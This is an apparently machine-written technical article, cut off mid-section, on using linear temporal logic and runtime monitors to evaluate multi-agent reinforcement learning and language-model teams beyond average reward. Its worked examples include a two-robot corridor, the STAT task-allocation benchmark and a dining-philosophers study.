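# Temporal logic specifications for evaluating multi-agent behaviour beyond average reward

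## Traces, temporal formulas and runtime monitors

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how events may follow one another in time, for example that two robots never occupy the same spot, that a request is answered within five steps, or that a job eventually finishes. Amir Pnueli proposed one of these languages, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Researchers have since adopted it to evaluate groups of artificial agents, which can fail in the same ways as programs sharing a machine. Two agents may seize the same resource at once, or one may wait for a turn that never comes. A specification is a formula that is either true or false of a complete record of what the agents did, and a program called a monitor can often determine which while the agents are still running.

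Most published results on multi-agent teams rely on average reward. This is a reasonable measure of how much a team gets done, but it does not show which agent did what or in what order. A surprising number of team failures come from actions taken in the wrong order.

### The team and its average

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents, by trial and error, towards one shared goal. *Position* (Lee, Sathish and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard description of such a team. At each step the world is in some state s, and each agent picks an action based only on its own partial observation of that state. Together, these actions form the joint action a, and the team receives a single number, the reward R(s, a). The joint policy is the full set of rules by which the agents choose their actions. The return is the total reward over one episode, a run from start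 to finish. "Average reward" can mean either the mean reward per step or the mean return per episode, so it is worth checking which one a paper reports.

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviews how 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 turned returns into results. Researchers usually pause training at regular intervals, run a number of evaluation episodes with the agents' current policies, and record the scores. They repeat the training with a few different random seeds and aggregate over those runs as well. Many of the papers omitted how often evaluation took place or how many episodes it used, and a third reported no measure of uncertainty. Gorsane and colleagues also showed that the choice of test maps can change a ranking. In published data on 14 maps of a StarCraft benchmark, the algorithm QMIX beat VDN, but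 the difference in performance vanished on a plausible-looking selection of six of those maps.

To remedy this, they propose confidence intervals, an agreed set of tasks, and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores so that a few extreme runs do not dominate. They argue that these statistical tools fit cooperative teams exactly, since a team with a shared reward has only one return to track. That seems right for comparing two learning algorithms on the same score. The tools make the average more trustworthy, but they still summarise performance as an average. Four years later, Lee and colleagues still describe the standard benchmarks as reporting final return without recording whether a team recovers after conditions change.

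A small invented example makes the limits of the average easy to see. Two robots, A and B, carry loads through a corridor that has room for one of them. A crossing takes one step. Each robot always has another load to carry, so at every step it is either in the corridor or waiting to enter. The team earns 1 for each robot that crosses in a step, and an episode lasts 12 steps. Here are four joint policies for the pair:

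- P1 alternates: A, B, A, B, and so on to step 12.
- P2 sends A at every step, and B never moves.
- P3 sends both robots in at every odd step. The simulator counts both crossings, though there is room for one, and the resulting jam keeps both robots out at every even step.
- P4 sends A six times, then B six times.

All four have a return of 12 and an average of 1 per step. The reward at each step is the number of robots in the corridor, so shuffling the steps or swapping the robots' names doesn't change the total. Nothing in the example is random, so more episodes and seeds would still give 12, the interquartile mean would be the same for all four, and the confidence intervals would have zero width.

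Discounting, which many learning algorithms apply, makes matters slightly worse. It multiplies the reward of each further step by another factor of γ, a number just below 1, so early reward counts for more. Over any odd step and the even step after it, P3 then collects 2 while the other three collect 1 + γ, so the policy with the collisions ranks highest.

Changing the reward solves only part of the problem. A collision penalty would lower P3's score, but enough extra crossings would offset it. Separate totals for each robot would expose P2, with 12 crossings for A and none for B, but they would not distinguish P1 from P4. In both, each robot crosses six times without incident, and only the waiting times differ.

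### Formulas over a trace

A temporal formula is evaluated on a trace, the sequence of labelled steps from one run. A label, or atomic proposition, is a yes-or-no fact about a step. Four labels are enough for the corridor: in_A, in_B, wait_A and wait_B. The trace of P1 begins {in_A, wait_B}, {in_B, wait_A}, and the trace of P3 begins {in_A, in_B}, {wait_A, wait_B}. The choice of labels limits what a formula can describe. These traces don't record the robots' speed, so no formula over them can refer to it.

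Formulas combine labels with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), and with operators for time:

| Formula | Holds at step i when | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | there is a step i+1, and φ holds there | X in_B holds at step 1 of P1 |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at step i or at some later step | F in_B holds at step 1 of P4, because of step 7 |
| G φ (always) | φ holds at step i and at every later step | G in_A holds at step 1 of P2 |
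| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some step j, at or after i, and φ holds at every step from i to j−1 | wait_B U in_B holds at step 1 of P4 and fails at step 1 of P2 |
| F≤k φ (within k steps) | φ holds at one of the steps i to i+k | F≤2 in_B at step 1 concerns steps 1, 2 and 3 |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 1. The formula F φ is short for "true U φ", G φ for ¬F ¬φ, and F≤2 φ for φ ∨ X(φ ∨ X φ).

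Pnueli's LTL applies to infinite traces. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi study the same formulas on finite traces and call this version of the logic LTLf. The difference is harmless for most of what follows, but it matters where an episode ends.

The corridor has three natural requirements. Conflict avoidance, G ¬(in_A ∧ in_B), means that the robots are never in the corridor together. Bounded waiting, G(wait_i → F≤2 in_i) for each robot i, means that whenever robot i waits, it enters within two steps. The third requirement, F in_B, means only that B crosses at some point. The table gives the step at which each formula is decided.

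| Policy | Average per step | G ¬(in_A ∧ in_B) | G(wait_i → F≤2 in_i) | F in_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | no violation in 12 steps | no violation; A's request of step 12 still open | satisfied at step 2 |
| P2 | 1 | no violation in 12 steps | violated at step 3, for B | not satisfied in 12 steps |
| P3 | 1 | violated at step 1 | no violation; both requests of step 12 still open | satisfied at step 1 |
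| P4 | 1 | no violation in 12 steps | violated at step 3, for B | satisfied at step 7 |

Four policies that share one average now have four different rows. P3 gives both robots prompt service, and only conflict avoidance catches it. P2 and P4 violate bounded waiting at the same step for the same reason, and they could hardly do otherwise, since their first six steps are identical; what separates them is the crossing of B at step 7. (P4 goes on to violate bounded waiting for A as well, at step 9, two steps after A starts to wait.)

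Under P2, bounded waiting holds for A only because A never waits, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. P1 looks fair, but researchers use "fairness" for several different requirements, and P1 does not necessarily meet them all. Each entry is also either yes or no, so B waiting one step too long counts the same as B waiting forever. Some logics distinguish these cases by giving each trace a number, called its robustness, that measures how far it is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula.

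### Safety and liveness

A single bad step refutes conflict avoidance, but no experiment of limited length can refute F in_B, the formula for "B crosses at some point". However many times A goes back and forth, B might still cross at the next step.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave this contrast formal definitions. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of executions. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning with no infinite continuation in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one infinite continuation in P. Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does. Their examples of safety include mutual exclusion, which is the corridor's conflict avoidance, and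 freedom from deadlock. Their examples of liveness include guaranteed service, where every request is eventually answered.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. The formula wait_B U in_B requires that B keep waiting until it is in the corridor, which is a safety property, and that B eventually be in the corridor, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part is the smallest safety property that contains P. The liveness part contains all executions except those that are in the safety part but outside P. The intersection of these two sets is exactly P, and the main step of the proof is showing that the second set is a liveness property.

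Bounded waiting is a safety property, even though, like a liveness property, it requires something good to happen. If B waits at step 1 and is still outside at steps 1, 2 and 3, no later event can undo the violation. Without the bound, the formula becomes G(wait_B → F in_B), which is a liveness property.

### How a monitor works

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, compares model checking and runtime monitoring, two broad ways to check a formula against a system. Model checking tests the formula against every possible run, but it needs a precise model of the system, and the number of states in such a model tends to become very large. A runtime monitor tests only the runs that occur. It needs no model, so it works on a black box, and it usually needs little memory. Learned joint policies tend to be black boxes, because they consist of several neural networks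 acting inside a simulator, so monitoring is often the only practical way to check them. Its drawback is limited coverage, since twelve steps of P1 without a violation are evidence only about those twelve steps.

One way to build a monitor is formula progression. After each step the monitor rewrites the formula into whatever still has to hold from the next step on. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, give the rules for traces that end. While the run continues, they come to this:

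- A label becomes "true" if the step carries it and "false" if not.
- X φ becomes φ.
- G φ becomes "φ, rewritten for this step" ∧ G φ.
- F φ becomes "φ, rewritten for this step" ∨ F φ.
- F≤k φ becomes "φ, rewritten for this step" ∨ F≤k−1 φ, where F≤0 φ is simply φ.

The connectives stay where they are, and the monitor tidies up with the usual simplifications, such as "true ∧ φ" to φ. Write ψ for the bounded-waiting formula of robot B, G(wait_B → F≤2 in_B). Under P2 it goes through these stages:

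| After step | Labels at that step | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | ψ |
| 1 | in_A, wait_B | F≤1 in_B ∧ ψ |
| 2 | in_A, wait_B | in_B ∧ ψ |
| 3 | in_A, wait_B | false |

At step 1, B waits and is not in the corridor, so F≤2 in_B becomes F≤1 in_B, an obligation with one step fewer left, and the operator G keeps a fresh copy of ψ for later steps. At step 2, the old obligation becomes in_B, which requires B to be in the corridor at the next step. B is also waiting again, which creates a new obligation, F≤1 in_B, but the monitor can drop it because a crossing at step 3 would satisfy both. At step 3, in_B is false, which makes the whole conjunction false and produces the violation shown in the table of policies.

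Under P1 the first stage is the same. When B crosses at step 2, the obligation F≤1 in_B becomes "true" and drops out, leaving the original ψ. As long as the robots alternate, the formula switches between ψ and F≤1 in_B ∧ ψ.

Rewriting alone may detect a violation only after it has become certain. Suppose one formula combines conflict avoidance with bounded waiting for both robots, and the corridor is empty at steps 1 and 2 while both robots wait. Because both deadlines fall on step 3, the formula that remains after step 2 includes in_A ∧ in_B as well as G ¬(in_A ∧ in_B). These cannot both hold, so a violation is already certain, even though the robots have neither collided nor missed a deadline. To detect such cases, Winkler and colleagues follow each rewriting with a satisfiability check, which tests whether any continuation would make the remaining formula true. "Anticipatory" in their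 title means that the monitor reports a violation at the earliest step at which it is certain, which here is step 2.

The older and more common method builds an automaton before the run. On any trace, rewriting ψ produces only four different formulas: ψ, F≤1 in_B ∧ ψ, in_B ∧ ψ, and "false". Each formula becomes a state, with arrows between the states for the possible labels. For ψ the result is little more than a counter of how long B has been waiting. During the run the monitor follows one arrow per step, without rewriting any formulas. Building the automaton can be difficult because the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. In practice the number is often modest. For 54 formulas from a well-known collection of specification patterns, Bauer and colleagues found monitors with about as many states as the formula had symbols.

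Winkler and colleagues compared progression with automata on 4,471 pairs of formula and trace from a program synthesis competition and 3,637 pairs from business-process logs, with a limit of 180 seconds per pair. Progression finished 18% more pairs than automata did, but automata were about twice as fast on the pairs that both finished. The gap in pairs finished was widest on the business logs, where the formula is a conjunction of many small constraints. Progression finished 3,535 of those pairs and automata finished 2,621. A combined method, which starts with progression and switches to the automaton once a parallel thread has built it, finished about 30% more pairs than automata alone. When the formulas also contained arithmetic over numeric variables, progression handled 32 of 36 cases, compared with 19 for the better of two automaton tools.

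An evaluator who checks a few short formulas over thousands of episodes of a team's behaviour builds each automaton only once, so the time spent building it hardly matters. Combining all of a large team's requirements into one formula, or writing formulas about battery levels and distances, is closer to the cases in which the automata timed out.

The number of formulas grows quickly with team size. Conflict avoidance takes one formula for every pair of robots, which is 1 for two robots and 45 for ten. Demir and Ulus (2026), in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, keep such properties separate but compile them into one monitor, which evaluates each shared part once per step and outputs a verdict for each property. They report throughput between 2 and 12 times that of conventional monitoring, depending on the configuration. Their formulas look backwards in time. Bounded waiting becomes,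 roughly, "at no step so far had B gone without a crossing since a request made two steps before". A formula about the past has a definite value at every step, so there is no need to decide, as there is with formulas about the future, what verdict to give in the middle of a run.

### Three verdicts

P1 has just completed step 5 without a collision. Is G ¬(in_A ∧ in_B) true? A monitor limited to "true" and "false" has to commit itself too early, and Bauer and colleagues regard either answer as misleading. They add a third. Let u be the finite trace so far. The verdict on a formula φ is

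- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of u makes φ true;
- violated, if no infinite continuation of u makes φ true;
- inconclusive, in all other cases.

A trace with the verdict "satisfied" is called a good prefix, and one with the verdict "violated" is called a bad prefix. Once the monitor reaches either verdict, it never changes. F in_B is satisfied at step 2 of P1, and conflict avoidance is violated at step 1 of P3. On P1, conflict avoidance is still inconclusive at step 12 and would remain so however long the run continued without a collision, because the robots could always collide at the next step. Every "no violation" in the table of policies is strictly an inconclusive verdict, which is the best possible result for a safety property over an open-ended run.

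The unbounded formula G(wait_B → F in_B) requires that whenever B waits, it eventually gets in. Any finite trace can continue with B in the corridor at every later step, which answers every request and makes the formula true, or with A in the corridor at every later step while B waits forever, which makes it false. The verdict is therefore inconclusive at every step, and the monitor has a single state that always outputs "inconclusive".

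Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace an ugly prefix if the verdict stays "inconclusive" however the trace continues, and they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. Safety properties are monitorable, as are formulas like F in_B, which a good prefix can confirm, and some formulas of neither kind, such as ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. Non-monitorable formulas are common in practice. Of 97 usable formulas in the pattern collection, all drawn from specifications written for real systems, 43 produced a monitor that can only output "inconclusive" (the paper gives 44 elsewhere).

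Putting a bound on the wait makes the requirement checkable. With F≤k in place of F, a request followed by k further steps without service is a bad prefix, and the monitor can output "violated" as soon as the deadline passes. The verdicts depend on the bound, though. P1 meets every bound from k = 1 upwards. P4 makes B wait from step 1 to step 7, so it violates bounded waiting for every k up to 5, but at k = 6 it completes the 12 steps without a violation. P2 never lets B in, and its violation comes at step k + 1. If k is 12 or more, the episode ends before the deadline and the monitor reports no violation even for P2. The logic doesn't determine how long a robot may reasonably wait, which is a judgement about warehouses, but an evaluator can at least make sure that the episodes are much longer than the bound.

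### When the episode ends

Evaluation episodes end, so an evaluator can treat each trace as complete. LTLf does this, which makes every formula either true or false at the end of the episode. However, some familiar LTL formulas have a different meaning in LTLf, even though they are written the same way.

The worst case is G F in_A. On an infinite trace it means that A crosses infinitely often, so one would use it to specify that A never starves. On a finite trace it means that, from every step, A is in the corridor at that step or a later one. No step follows the last one, so A must be in the corridor then, and if it is, the condition also holds at every earlier step. As De Giacomo and Vardi point out, G F in_A and F G in_A are therefore equivalent on finite traces, since both require only that in_A hold at the last step.

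In the corridor this gives misleading results. P1 fails G F in_A because step 12 belongs to B, although A has crossed six times at regular intervals. P2 passes the same formula even though it starves B, and P3 fails the formula for both robots. If the episode ended one step earlier, P1 would pass for A and fail for B. P1's result therefore depends only on whether the episode has an odd or even number of steps when an evaluator uses the infinite-trace formula unchanged.

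De Giacomo and Vardi note that the conditional form G(wait_A → F in_A) keeps a sensible meaning on finite traces, namely that every request is answered before the end. Even conditional formulas can cause problems when combined. In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali give an example that fits P1 well. With the corridor's labels, it requires that A crosses at some point, that every crossing by A is followed by one by B and vice versa, and that the two never cross together. Endless alternation satisfies this, but no finite trace does, because the last crossing would need a crossing by the other robot either at the same step, which is forbidden, or later, when there are no more crossings.

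Some people try to get round the problem by padding the finite trace with an endless tail, in which a special "end" label holds and all others are false, so that they can use a tool made for infinite traces. De Giacomo and colleagues worked out exactly when this is safe. It is safe for all but one of the standard patterns in Declare, a language for describing business processes. It is not safe for G F in_A, which P2 satisfies on its 12 steps but fails after padding, because A never crosses in the tail.

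Some requests are still open when the trace ends. Under P1, A is waiting at step 12, the last step, and would have entered at step 13. F≤2 in_A is false at step 12 because the operator X requires a next step. P1, the best of the four policies, therefore violates bounded waiting in LTLf only because of the last step. A second operator, the weak next X_w, is true when no next step exists. If bounded waiting is written as G(wait_i → (in_i ∨ X_w(in_i ∨ X_w in_i))), a request whose deadline falls after the end of the trace does not count as a violation. P1 and P3 then satisfy bounded waiting, while P2 and P4 still violate it at step 3.

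A monitor can also distinguish the two situations. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, split the inconclusive verdict into "possibly false", for a trace with an unanswered request, and "possibly true", for one with no request outstanding. Winkler and colleagues compute a matching set of four states for LTLf by rewriting the formula twice at every step, once as if the trace ended there and once as if it continued. At step 12 of P1, the bounded-waiting formula for A is false if the trace ends but can still be satisfied if it continues. They call this a current violation, as opposed to a permanent one.

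The finer verdicts also give some information about the unbounded formula, which no finite trace can settle. Under P2, G(wait_B → F in_B) is "possibly false" at all 12 steps. Under P1, the corresponding formula for A alternates between "possibly true" and "possibly false" from one step to the next. Both formulas end on the same verdict, so the last line of the log does not show this difference.

In the business processes that Declare describes, an execution may end only when no constraint is pending. A reinforcement learning episode usually ends at a fixed time limit, even if requests are still open. It is sensible to count these open requests separately from failures and successes, and to state which reading of "next" the formula uses. The count matters more as the bound grows. With a bound of two steps, only requests made in the last two of the 12 steps can still be open when the episode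 ends, whereas with a bound of eleven, any request made after step 1 can be.

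## Conflict avoidance in learned task allocation

In task allocation, a team of agents divides a list of jobs among its members. The simplest failure is that two agents pick the same job. Unlike the robots in the corridor, which competed for a single space, these agents can compete for every job on the list. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) presents a test environment in which such conflicts are easy to observe. The paper logs and counts events without using temporal logic, but a short formula can express its main event, and its figures show how much counting that event adds to an evaluation based on return.

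### The STAT benchmark

In STAT, the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed, all agents start at the same point on a rectangular grid with tasks scattered over it. A free agent selects one of the remaining tasks, travels straight to it without being able to switch on the way, works on it for a fixed number of steps, and is then free again. Every agent sees the whole state, and STAT leaves out collisions and route planning, so agents have little to learn except which task to choose.

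When several agents select the same task at one step, the nearest agent keeps it, and the others idle for that step and then choose again. The task leaves the list immediately, so agents can contest each task only once per episode. Agents cannot choose to idle while tasks remain, so any agent that idles during that time does so because it lost a conflict.

The reward has no term for conflicts. Each agent loses 1 point per step, except when it completes a task. It then earns a base amount, which starts at 30 and falls by half a point every ten steps, plus a bonus that grows with the number of tasks the team has completed. An agent that misses a turn loses the same 1 point as an agent that moves, so a conflict lowers the return only if it delays task completion.

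Cardei and colleagues trained nine algorithms with five random seeds each. DQN and FDQN use a central controller that chooses tasks for every agent. With VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAPPO and MAA2C, agents share information during training but then act independently. With IQL and IPPO, they also learn independently. The nine configurations range from 3 agents with 6 tasks to 9 agents with 25 tasks and 5 agents with 100 tasks. Besides return, the measures include contested tasks (tasks that more than one agent selects at the same step), lost turns, and throughput (the number of tasks completed per step). Contested tasks and lost turns are averaged per decision opportunity, meaning each time agents choose tasks.

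With a label select(i,j) for "agent i selects task j at this step", conflict avoidance becomes

G ¬(select(i,j) ∧ select(k,j)), for every pair of different agents i and k and every task j.

That makes 18 formulas for 3 agents and 6 tasks, and 1,000 for 5 agents and 100 tasks. The label has to record the agents' choices before the nearest-agent rule applies. After the rule applies, no two agents hold the same task, so a formula about held tasks would be true of every policy and test only the simulator.

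### Similar returns with different conflicts

Comparing the algorithms two at a time within each configuration gave 276 pairs. In 121 of them the mean returns differed by at most 1%. Of those 121 pairs, 31 differed by a factor of two or more in contested tasks and 38 in lost turns, and 9 differed by a factor of five or more in at least one of the two. (The pairs are not all independent evidence, since MAPPO and IPPO have identical figures in seven of the nine configurations.)

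Three such pairs appear below. The last column is the number of tasks divided by the throughput, which gives the approximate time to finish them all.

| Configuration | Algorithm | Return | Contested tasks per opportunity | Lost turns per opportunity | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 6 tasks, 5×3 grid | IPPO | 214.9 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 11.9 |
| | MAA2C | 213.8 | 0.207 | 0.226 | 12.6 |
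| 5 agents, 50 tasks, 50×30 grid | MAA2C | 2,671.8 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 265 |
| | IQL | 2,674.9 | 0.124 | 0.218 | 265 |
| 5 agents, 100 tasks, 50×30 grid | MAA2C | 6,090.2 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 505 |
| | IQL | 6,106.4 | 0.101 | 0.154 | 493 |

On the small grid, MAA2C has five times as many contested tasks as IPPO and takes about 6% longer, but its return is only 0.5% lower. Most of the return comes from rewards for completed tasks, which both teams receive in full, so differences in speed barely affect the total. With 50 tasks, IQL loses more than six times as many turns as MAA2C but finishes in the same time, and with 100 tasks it finishes slightly sooner.

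Central control did not prevent conflicts either. FDQN chooses for all agents at once, so it could assign each a different task. With 5 agents and 12 tasks, it still had 0.260 contested tasks per opportunity, the same rate as IQL, whose agents learn separately.

### Do conflicts matter if the return is the same?

IQL loses nine times as many turns as MAA2C and still finishes first, so lost turns may not matter. The large-grid configurations can be used to test this because they vary team size and the number of tasks separately. Each table cell gives the mean return, followed by lost turns per opportunity.

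| Algorithm | 5 agents, 25 tasks | 9 agents, 25 tasks | 5 agents, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 872 / 0.084 | 929 / 0.171 | 6,090 / 0.017 |
| FDQN | 858 / 0.099 | 910 / 0.270 | 6,075 / 0.027 |
| MAPPO and IPPO | 846 / 0.107 | 908 / 0.241 | 5,974 / 0.036 |
| VDN | 867 / 0.148 | 909 / 0.360 | 5,900 / 0.132 |
| QMIX | 856 / 0.178 | 900 / 0.365 | 5,934 / 0.102 |
| QTRAN | 853 / 0.256 | 889 / 0.470 | 6,144 / 0.135 |
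| IQL | 854 / 0.328 | 872 / 0.615 | 6,106 / 0.154 |

The results with 100 tasks support the objection well. The two algorithms with the most lost turns have the highest returns, and no algorithm is significantly worse than the best. The nearest-agent rule works rather like a quick auction, in which several agents bid for a task, the closest one gets it, and the others lose one step out of about 500.

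In a further experiment, Cardei and colleagues retrained three algorithms with 5 agents and 12 tasks, adding a penalty of 1 point for every agent that lost a turn. The conflict rate fell by 22% for FDQN, 12% for QMIX and 4% for IQL, while the task return, which excludes the penalty, changed by less than 0.4%. They take this as evidence that the return misses a real change in behaviour, but it is equally good evidence that these particular conflicts did the team very little harm.

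With 5 agents and 25 tasks, IQL's return is 2% below MAA2C's, which is not a significant difference. With 9 agents the gap is 6% and significant, and IQL takes about 97 steps to finish, compared with 92 for MAA2C. The four extra agents add 57 points to MAA2C's return and 18 to IQL's. The three algorithms that lose the most turns with 9 agents (QMIX, QTRAN and IQL) are also the three with returns significantly below the best.

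Lost turns at 5 agents predicted return at 9 agents better than return at 5 agents did. Ranking the seven rows by fewest lost turns at 5 agents gives almost the same order as ranking them by return at 9 agents, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Ranking them by return at 5 agents gives a correlation of 0.71 with the 9-agent order. MAPPO had the lowest return at 5 agents but few lost turns, and it moved up to the middle of the table at 9. This is one comparison of seven rows with overlapping confidence intervals, and the algorithms were trained from scratch at each team size. Cardei and colleagues also warn that their comparisons between algorithms do not establish causes. Still, one would expect this kind of pattern if conflicts did less harm in a small team than in a large one.

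A simple calculation suggests why team size matters more than load. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) consider N agents that choose independently from the same probability distribution over K targets. The chance that all of them pick different targets is at most (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N−1)/K). For 5 agents, this limit is 0.90 with 100 targets and 0.65 with 25, but for 9 agents and 25 targets it is only 0.19. Trained agents can exceed it by learning different preferences, and in STAT they all choose at the same time mainly at the start. Crowding still gets worse as teams grow.

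The harm a conflict does also depends on how the environment resolves it. The environment that Yuan and colleagues built has no nearest-agent rule, and two agents that select the same exclusive target both get nothing. In one test, two copies of a language model, with no randomness in their answers, had 10 steps to collect 8 balls. They never completed an episode, because after each collision both revised their choice in the same way. The same formula describes the conflict in this environment and in STAT, but a violation in STAT wastes one agent's step, while a violation in this environment can make the whole team fail the task. A team of real robots without an arbiter may well be closer to the second case.

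### One verdict or a count

A monitor for conflict avoidance outputs "violated" at the first contested task, and that verdict is final. This is appropriate if a single conflict is a disaster, but in STAT it would give most policies the same verdict. Five agents can take on at most five tasks per opportunity, so 100 tasks need at least 20 opportunities. At IQL's rate of 0.101 contested tasks per opportunity, an episode would average at least two.

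The verdict quickly becomes less useful as episodes get longer, because it partly depends on how long the evaluator lets them run. Suppose an episode has 50 opportunities for conflict, and each independently leads to one with a probability equal to the measured rate. About 45% of MAA2C's episodes would then be free of conflict, compared with 0.5% of IQL's. With 200 opportunities, the figures would be 4% and practically zero, so both policies would fail nearly every time even though neither had changed.

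The number of violations per step or per opportunity is more informative, since it doesn't grow merely because the episode is longer. The time to the first violation also shows when conflicts start, which a rate doesn't. If all five STAT agents choose the same task at the start, and those that lose it keep choosing the same task as each other, the team has 4 contested tasks and 10 lost turns before every agent is on its way to a task. A policy that does this and then never conflicts again can have the same average as one that conflicts occasionally throughout. Episodes without violations have no time to first violation, and dropping them would make a good policy look worse. A median over all episodes, with these counted as longer than the time limit, is therefore safer than a mean over the rest. The share of episodes without violations is also worth reporting, especially where one conflict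 means a crash.

The evaluator must also decide what counts as one violation. When g agents select the same task, they produce 1 contested task, g − 1 lost turns, and g(g − 1)/2 violated formulas, one for each pair. With 9 agents and 25 tasks, IQL has only 17% more contested tasks than MAA2C (0.173 against 0.148) but 3.6 times as many lost turns. On average, about 4.5 IQL agents select each contested task, which violates at least eight pair formulas. Counting only contested tasks would make the two policies look about equally good at avoiding conflicts.

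*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) builds finer distinctions into the verdict itself, using a version of LTL in which "always p" has five truth values: p holds always, always from some point on, infinitely often, only finitely often, or never. This separates a drone that is unsteady only during take-off from one that never becomes steady. The five values are less useful for counting conflicts. After any finite trace with both good and bad steps, the monitor can rule out "always" and "never" but can't distinguish between the other three, so an episode with one conflict gets the same output as an episode with fifty.

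*Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (Medhat, Joshi and colleagues, 2014) builds tolerance into the formula with quantifiers such as "for at least 95% of all sockets". Applied to STAT, this could require that at least 95% of tasks never become contested. The monitor can also output "currently true" or "currently false" while the percentage may still change. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) uses "counting" in a different sense. It counts the further steps needed to satisfy or violate a formula, so a team that has avoided conflict for 500 steps is still only one step away from a violation.

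Agents can have few conflicts and still perform badly. Cardei and colleagues also tested a simulated warehouse in which robots block each other's way. In a layout with four robots, 0.16% of MAPPO's forward moves were blocked, compared with 2.3% of IPPO's. The robots trained with MAPPO rarely blocked each other because they did hardly any work, making 0.12 deliveries per episode compared with 2.7 for IPPO. In another of their environments, some food items need two agents to load them together, so the conflict formula would forbid what the team has to do.

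### Searching for failures

Average figures come from random starting positions, which may include few difficult ones. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use random sampling and a genetic algorithm to search for starting positions from which a trained team does badly. The genetic algorithm takes the two worst-scoring starts from a population of 200, mixes their positions, changes some of them slightly, and repeats.

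To save computation, a filter called DisQ first decides whether a starting position is worth trying. It works on agents trained by Q-learning, each of which estimates future return separately. Because the agents share a reward, their estimates should roughly agree. DisQ takes each agent's highest estimate at the starting position, sums the differences between all pairs of agents, and runs the episode only if the sum exceeds a threshold set so that about one in ten random starts passes.

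The clearest success came in a game where one agent knows the goal but cannot move, and has to direct another agent to it. With separately trained agents, random testing found failures in 5% of episodes (1,250 of 25,000), the genetic search in 11%, and the genetic search with DisQ filtering in 23% (1,008 of 4,444).

In one version of Simple Spread, a game in which agents have to cover several landmarks without colliding, the filter reduced the genetic search's failure rate from 21% to 6%. It made no difference to the failure rate in a game about fighting zombies. In 63% to 85% of the failures in the zombie game, the agents' estimates never diverged beyond the threshold.

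Gross and colleagues do not use temporal logic either. They define a failure as an episode with a return in roughly the lowest 5% of those from random testing, so their tests miss problems that don't lower the return enough. In Simple Spread, agents that shared one network collided in 22% of failures and 16% of other episodes, while agents that trained separately collided in 48% of failures and 22% of other episodes. Since failures make up only about 5% of episodes, these figures imply that roughly nine in ten episodes with a collision did not count as failures, although the formula G ¬collide(i,k) would flag them all.

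They chose the return for a practical reason, because it comes in degrees. A genetic algorithm must rank two starts by how bad they are even when both pass or both fail, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't allow. The number of violations, or the time to the first one, could also provide this ranking. Gross and colleagues note that a tester can use explicit criteria for unsafe events instead without changing how DisQ selects its cases.

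### Redundant and late actions in a shared kitchen

Similar problems appear in teams of language models. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) is a cooking game for a chef and an assistant, with 30 tasks at six levels of complexity. *Beyond Task Success* extends it with kitchens in which either agent could finish the dish alone, so cooperation only saves effort. Finishing the dish is therefore weak evidence of teamwork, because one agent may have done everything.

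Across three model families, high success often coincided with redundant actions, requests that the partner answered late or never, and corrections by the program that checks the agents' actions. Results also depended strongly on which model played which role. Prompts encouraging the agents to reason about each other's thinking improved some measures but did not reliably remove the problems.

The study's abstract describes an audit of traces and mentions no temporal logic, but formulas can express two of these failures. A late answer violates G(ask(a) → F≤k do(a)). This is the bounded-waiting formula with a request for action a replacing a robot at the corridor. A redundant action violates G(done(a) → ¬do(a)), where done(a) means that someone had already completed a before the current step. A team can violate both formulas and still serve the dish. The second formula's labels must distinguish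 individual onions, or the monitor would report a violation whenever a recipe calls for chopping two.

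## Progress and deadlock among language models at the dining philosophers' table

In STAT, the environment settles every conflict, so at least one agent on the team is always making progress. Jobs that need two shared resources at once are riskier, because every agent can end up holding one resource and waiting for another. No agent can work then, even though no two agents ever held the same resource at the same time.

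The standard example is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra set as an exam question in 1965. Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* describes five philosophers who alternate between thinking and eating at a shared table. In the usual version, one fork lies between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat.

Dijkstra first considers a simple rule: take the left fork, then the right fork, eat, and put both back. Neighbours never eat at the same time under this rule. But if all five get hungry together, each takes the left fork and then waits forever for the right one, which a neighbour is holding. This is a deadlock. Dijkstra then derives a solution that cannot deadlock, but points out that two philosophers can still starve the one sitting between them by timing their meals so that at least one of them is always eating.

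### A high reward without a single meal

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses language models as the philosophers. Each philosopher is a separate instance of the same model and has six tools: pick up the left or right fork, put down the left or right fork, eat, and think, which does nothing. The philosophers act in turn. Before each turn, the model is told who holds the two nearest forks and how many meals it has eaten. An episode lasts five rounds.

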